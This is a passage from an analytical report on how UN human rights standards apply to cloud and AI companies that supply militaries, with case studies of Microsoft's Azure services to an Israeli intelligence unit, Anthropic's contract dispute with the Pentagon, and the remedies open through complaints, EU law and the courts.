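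Ending the relationship is the last option. According to the commentary, this is harder when the relationship is "crucial", for example because it provides something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A defence ministry provides revenue, which does not clearly fit that description, even though losing a large contract may hurt the company badly. Whether or not the relationship is crucial, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing in response and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

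### What the seller cannot see

Suppliers object that they cannot prevent uses of their technology that they don't know about. Armies keep operations secret, and cloud companies promise not to read their customers' data. That promise also protects customers such as journalists, because a company able to inspect an army's files might be able to inspect theirs too.

The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies and civil society organizations, accepts in *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) that companies may not be able to see what governments do with their services. The initiative, which had held a private meeting on the subject, says a company should therefore check the customer's human rights record and ask whether it has any meaningful way to prevent misuse when it can see so little. Civil society experts also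 recommended that contracts let the company leave if the government breaks the terms or its international legal obligations.

After a sale, companies can learn of alleged harm from journalists, civil society and their own staff. The initiative notes that an allegation is easier to investigate if it names the product, the customer and the harm, as in the case of Microsoft and an Israeli military unit.

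Baydas (2025), in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*, doubts that arms makers are as ignorant as they say. Their contracts often include years of training, maintenance and upgrades, through which they learn a lot about how customers behave. A cloud company whose engineers answer an intelligence unit's support requests learns a lot about its customer too. Van Ho is blunter, and would excuse a company that did not know its parts were going into weapons only if no reasonable precaution could have predicted or prevented that use.

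These replies deal better with the decision to sell than with what happens afterwards. A ban on unlawful targeting does little if nobody can detect a breach. Baydas suggests contract clauses that require the customer to be open and to cooperate. An auditor with security clearance might be another option, but a ministry may refuse both. If the army has a bad record and will not accept any checks, the supplier cannot see how its product is used, and that is a good reason not to sell the army a service it could use for targeting. If the army has a better record, the supplier can reasonably accept more secrecy.

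### Licences and elected governments

Baydas reports that arms makers say the Guiding Principles do not fit their industry because the industry is closely tied to governments, which already assess and license its exports. They also argue that refusing a licensed sale puts a company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

But the Guiding Principles apply to every industry, licensed or not. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), also gives practical reasons not to rely on a licence. Governments want to supply their own forces, protect jobs and strengthen alliances, and their export laws often leave them room to approve a risky sale. Exports to the Saudi-led coalition continued even though UN experts found that some of its air strikes in Yemen might amount to war crimes. Baydas cites US government auditors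 who counted at least $54.6 billion in American military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2015 and 2021.

The objection is even weaker for a cloud company. The Working Group counts cloud services used with weapons as part of the arms sector, but notes that the Arms Trade Treaty does not specifically mention goods with both civilian and military uses. A sale to the defence ministry of the company's home country is not an export, so the company may have no export licence to rely on.

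The worry about competition is more serious, because a careful company may lose the contract. Baydas replies that due diligence reduces legal risk and attracts investors and employees. That will be true for some companies, but not necessarily all. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights even when it costs them money. A law requiring due diligence from all suppliers would address the worry better.

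A different objection is about democracy. If an army depends on technology from a few companies, their executives could end up deciding which operations the country can carry out. Voters cannot remove a cloud company's board as they can a government that fights a war badly. An executive may also know much less than the defence ministry about the threat.

The usual reply is that a company that declines to sell a tool is deciding its own conduct, and the government can buy the tool elsewhere or build it. The government may also be able to compel the company by law. Van Ho makes an exception for compulsory orders from a company's home state, and under principle 23 a company facing conflicting requirements should still honour human rights as far as it can. Elected governments are also bound by the law of war, and the people their armies bomb abroad usually had no vote in electing them.

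This reply is most convincing when there are several suppliers and the company states its limits before signing a contract. It is less convincing if the only supplier shuts down a system during a battle, or refuses a lawful use because its executives dislike the government's policy. The Guiding Principles, which address harm to people, do not support a refusal on policy grounds alone. Governments also contest limits agreed in advance, as in the US government's dispute with Anthropic.

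Bruun and Goussac worry about the opposite outcome, in which a state leaves too much to its supplier. They found almost no mention of humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. A website is weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know. A stronger reason for concern is that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how and where the army uses a system, which no designer can settle in advance. Bruun and Goussac want states to remain able to test suppliers' claims themselves.

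Under principle 11 of the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility does not reduce the state's own obligations. OHCHR likewise says that a bank's responsibility does not reduce its client's. In practice, a ministry could still cite its supplier's review when asked why it did not do its own. The supplier can make this harder by stating what it tested and which legal judgements it has left to the army.

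### Can a supplier to one army be impartial?

A company that supplies one army cannot be impartial in the way the Working Group wants. Paragraph 60 of the 2020 report covers "any activity or public statement that may be construed as supporting either side". Taken literally, this would rule out selling a targeting tool to any army at war, and probably selling data storage to its intelligence units.

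The paragraph appears in a passage about companies that have to deal with armed groups where they operate, so it was probably not written for such a supplier. The advice in that passage came partly from a consultation with companies and humanitarian organisations, and the Working Group says it is based on personal experience and anecdotal evidence. The literal reading also fits badly with the Working Group's note on the arms sector, in which it asks arms companies to carry out due diligence on their sales. That would be pointless if they could never supply an army at war.

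The narrower reading is better, but even under it, Tarnfield could not sell to one army and then cite paragraph 60 as proof of its neutrality. It could still follow the paragraph's instruction not to excuse either side's abuses.

People who favour arming a state that is defending itself argue that the UN Charter recognises the right of self-defence against armed attack, and that a company that treats the invader and the invaded alike may help the stronger side. One of Van Ho's examples gives this argument some support. A company sells warship parts to a state that has already invaded a neighbour, which makes another invasion more likely, and Van Ho counts this as a harm even before any unlawful attack. If arming an aggressor can do harm in this way, helping its victim resist might prevent harm.

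A company can also help one side without abandoning civilians on the other. The Global Network Initiative describes how the internet company Cloudflare protected Ukrainian government websites at the start of Russia's invasion while resisting calls to cut Russians off from the internet.

The argument has limits, because both sides in a war often claim to be defending themselves, and a company may have a financial reason to believe its customer. A defending army can also commit war crimes. If it tortures prisoners or shells a town indiscriminately, its supplier faces the same test for contribution as the invader's supplier.

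## What companies have done and who can enforce the standards

In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, the non-profit Business and Human Rights Centre (then abbreviated as BHRRC) asked 104 technology companies about their heightened due diligence in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Four replied, and the results are in *Switched off* (BHRRC, 2024).

Ericsson, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and TikTok answered the Centre's specific questions. Meta instead sent information about its response to the conflict, which the Centre counted as a fourth reply. Of the four, only Hewlett Packard Enterprise had a policy with extra due diligence for conflict areas, only TikTok mentioned humanitarian law, and none described using leverage. In a similar survey about Ukraine, 26% of 72 technology companies had replied. Amazon answered that survey but not the one about Gaza, and Google and Microsoft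 answered neither.

A company's silence is weak evidence that it did no due diligence, since it may do the work and refuse to discuss it. The Centre also campaigns on the issue, and in the same briefing it calls the response rate "damning" and urges investors and governments to insist on heightened due diligence. It chose companies that news reports, digital rights groups or researchers had already connected with the conflict, so they do not represent the whole industry. It also later corrected errors in its data on company contacts. But due diligence includes telling the public how a company deals with risks to people, and very few of these companies would do so even when asked.

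The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Accusations and actions* covers ten years of technology companies' responses to allegations of abuse. Such a record can show which companies engage with their critics, but a company can respond to every allegation without giving up any contracts.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft did not answer the Centre, but by 2025 its employees were raising similar concerns. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. The military could then cross-check this material with its AI targeting systems, according to Fortune's account of the investigation.

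On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. It said that interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents had produced no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged a large gap in what it could see. The reviews did not cover what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied.

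The Guardian and two Israeli partners published much more precise allegations on 6 August. As Amnesty International summarises them, Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, used Azure to collect, store, replay and analyse millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

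Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had never opened the ministry's files and had relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

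The evidence in the second review therefore came from records that Microsoft already held. The company could learn that a military customer was storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands without examining any intercepted calls. Some of those records may have been too recent for the first review, but Microsoft might well have found the rest in the spring if it had asked a better question. Suppliers are right that they often cannot see the end use, but they can use their own accounts and correspondence to work out where to ask.

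The cut-off also came late, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment, according to the extract published by BHRRC. Microsoft had enough leverage to stop the use of its own service, but there is no sign that it stopped the surveillance. Stopping the surveillance would probably have required Amazon and other cloud companies to refuse the same data.

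Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, is the company's most direct response to the UN standards. Microsoft describes its human rights programme as aligned with the Guiding Principles and uses their three categories of involvement. However, it does not say whether it contributed to the surveillance or was only directly linked to it, and under the Guiding Principles its responsibility to provide a remedy depends on that distinction. It offers nothing to the people whose calls the unit recorded.

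Microsoft promised to improve how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, look again at employees' foreign security clearances, and review its policies as circumstances change. It also said it would give staff more guidance, expand the channels through which they can raise concerns, and re-examine what triggers extra due diligence in conflict areas. These changes address weaknesses in the first review, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether they work. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that Microsoft left out staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary.

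Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services including translation, and it helps protect Israel's national cyberspace. In a letter of 7 May 2026, Amnesty, the digital rights group EFF and three other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a second warning from a coalition of legal groups on 7 December. The coalition wants Microsoft to publish the full findings, allow an independent investigation of every Israeli government contract that may contribute to violations, and end any service that may contribute to them. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. It has since disabled some services but has not accepted the wider accusation.

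### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, set limits on its use before any scandal but had no technical means of enforcing them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

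In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do in domestic surveillance. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

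Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 27 February. If the company still refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

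The statute the Pentagon first cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon argued in writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that its terms went further than the law, and that it had asked for a role in approving operations. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's argument, said the last point referred to a meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company for any exception to its two limits.

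Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two statutes. It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin found that its designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes Michael as replying that the company was still designated.

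Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the procurements that the second designation covers.

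Supporters of the government think Judge Lin underestimated the problem. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That argument would be strong if the company could switch off a system in the middle of a battle, but it is weaker when the company had only a contract term, agreed in advance, and the customer was free to buy elsewhere. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier but objected to the punishment.

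Anthropic's leverage came from the quality of its product. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on a draft contract. But Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal lost it a customer without depriving the military of the capability. Industry associations supported Anthropic in court, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The Pentagon would have found the two limits much harder to reject if the other suppliers had also insisted on them in their contracts.

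The two limits are also far narrower than the UN standards. One protects only Americans, whereas the Guiding Principles protect everyone, and neither prevents officers from using Claude to help choose targets that a human then approves. The case matters for the standards mainly because contract terms are one of the few safeguards the standards leave to a supplier that cannot see how its product is used. The Global Network Initiative expects the court decisions and contract negotiations to help determine how far companies can rely on such terms. So far, the two courts have disagreed about how severely the government may respond to such terms.

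### How critics cite the UN texts

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territory, relied on the standards in a 2025 report to the Human Rights Council, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, so the report is not a decision by the UN. Albanese used the three categories of involvement and heightened due diligence to assess companies including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir. She then went further, citing the International Court of Justice's rulings on Gaza and on the occupation to argue that companies should withdraw completely from dealings connected with the occupation.

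The Guiding Principles do not by themselves require companies to leave, since leaving is normally the last option. Albanese's demand depends on her reading of the court's rulings, and a company could accept the UN standards and still dispute that reading. She wrote to more than 45 companies and other entities named in the report, and 15 replied. Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese in July 2025, citing, among other things, her letters to American companies.

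The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, published on 17 June 2026, calls on companies and states to halt the supply of AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It cites the Guiding Principles on the three kinds of involvement, and the 2022 guide on the responsibility to respect humanitarian law and the greater risk of gross abuses in war. The statement says companies that cannot prevent or reduce these risks must not sign or fulfil the contracts. It covers AI developers as well as companies that store and process military data, and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir's Maven system.

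These citations are mostly fair, although the UN texts use "should" where the campaigners use "must". Under the three texts, each company should judge each customer and use, so it could still sell to a careful army. None of the texts calls for a general halt. The campaigners do because they add a factual claim that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm. If that is true, due diligence on a targeting system would nearly always lead a company to refuse the sale. A company that disagrees should be able to say which safeguard works and how it knows.

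Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in one deadly strike on Iran (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). The second remark makes the first less reassuring, because a supplier that does not know whether the army used its model can hardly know how carefully an officer checked the output.

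### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has guidelines for multinational companies, with a human rights chapter that follows the Guiding Principles. Each government that adheres to the OECD guidelines, including those of the United States and Israel, must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints. A union, a campaign group or an affected person can file a complaint without a lawyer. The office decides whether the complaint merits further examination, offers mediation, and then publishes a statement. Some offices also say whether the company followed the guidelines.

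The national offices that hear these complaints cannot order a company to pay compensation or end a contract, and the company can refuse to take part. It can also be hard to prove what a company supplied. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained that Bahrain had used surveillance software from the British firm Gamma International against activists. Nearly two years later the UK office criticised Gamma's lack of a human rights policy and due diligence, but could not verify that it had supplied Bahrain. Someone whose calls an army stored in a foreign data centre would face the same problem. A complaint is still useful where the failure lies in the company's own procedures, because the office can examine those without knowing what the army did.

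### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to turn the UN's due diligence process into binding law. Recital 42 refers companies in conflict-affected areas to the 2022 guide. Courts and regulators can use recitals to interpret a directive, but recitals do not themselves create legal duties.

The EU narrowed and delayed the directive in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, it now broadly applies to EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. It also covers some franchising and licensing businesses. The earlier thresholds for EU companies were 1,000 employees and €450 million, according to the law firm Eubelius. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national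 law. Companies' duties begin on 26 July 2029, and HSF Kramer gives 1 January 2030 as the start of reporting. The amendment also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so victims will depend on each country's law.

The largest cloud companies will probably meet the threshold, but the directive may not cover what their military customers do. Due diligence extends to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". After a sale, that chain includes only the distribution, transport and storage of products by business partners acting for the company, not a customer's use of a service. The chain also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses once a government has authorised their export.

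If the directive applied to Tarnfield, the company would probably have to examine the contractor whose labourers died building its data centre, because the contractor is a supplier. It would have no clear duty to examine the army that used its search tool to choose targets. The Guiding Principles cover both. A lawyer for the victims might argue that adapting an AI model for the army is part of Tarnfield's own operations, which the directive covers. No court can test this argument before 2029, but it is plausible when engineers have tuned a targeting system and much less so for ordinary storage.

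### Courts

US courts used to offer foreign victims a possible route to damages. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco Systems, alleging that its surveillance technology had helped the Chinese government persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco, six to three, on 23 June 2026. The Court held that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that foreigners had used to sue over abuses abroad, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover those who only aid and abet. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* confirms that the ruling covers both statutes.

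The decision matters a great deal here because the facts of the case were close to those of a cloud company supplying an army. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* describes such suits as having been a significant risk for multinationals, because they were expensive and could last for years whatever their merits. That risk gave companies a financial reason to take principle 23 seriously, but the decision removed much of it. Two months after the decision, a US court ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with a military customer. People harmed by a government abroad have largely lost the means to sue its supplier in US courts, although a supplier can still use those courts to defend the limits it sets on a government's use of its products.

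Some countries still allow claims under ordinary national law, as well as criminal cases. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, but some national courts can convict companies too. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make poison gas. In 2021, French investigating judges charged executives of the surveillance company Amesys with complicity in torture over sales to Gaddafi's Libya. Chemicals for poison gas are much easier to connect to a crime than data storage or translation. A prosecutor must also usually prove that the seller knew what the buyer was doing.

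Warning letters matter, even though no company has to answer them, because they make executives aware of the allegations. The groups that wrote to Microsoft in December 2026 described their first letter, a year earlier, as formal notice. Executives who have read detailed allegations and renewed the contract will find it harder to tell a court that they did not know. Such a letter does not prove that the allegations are true or that a service made a substantial difference to a crime.
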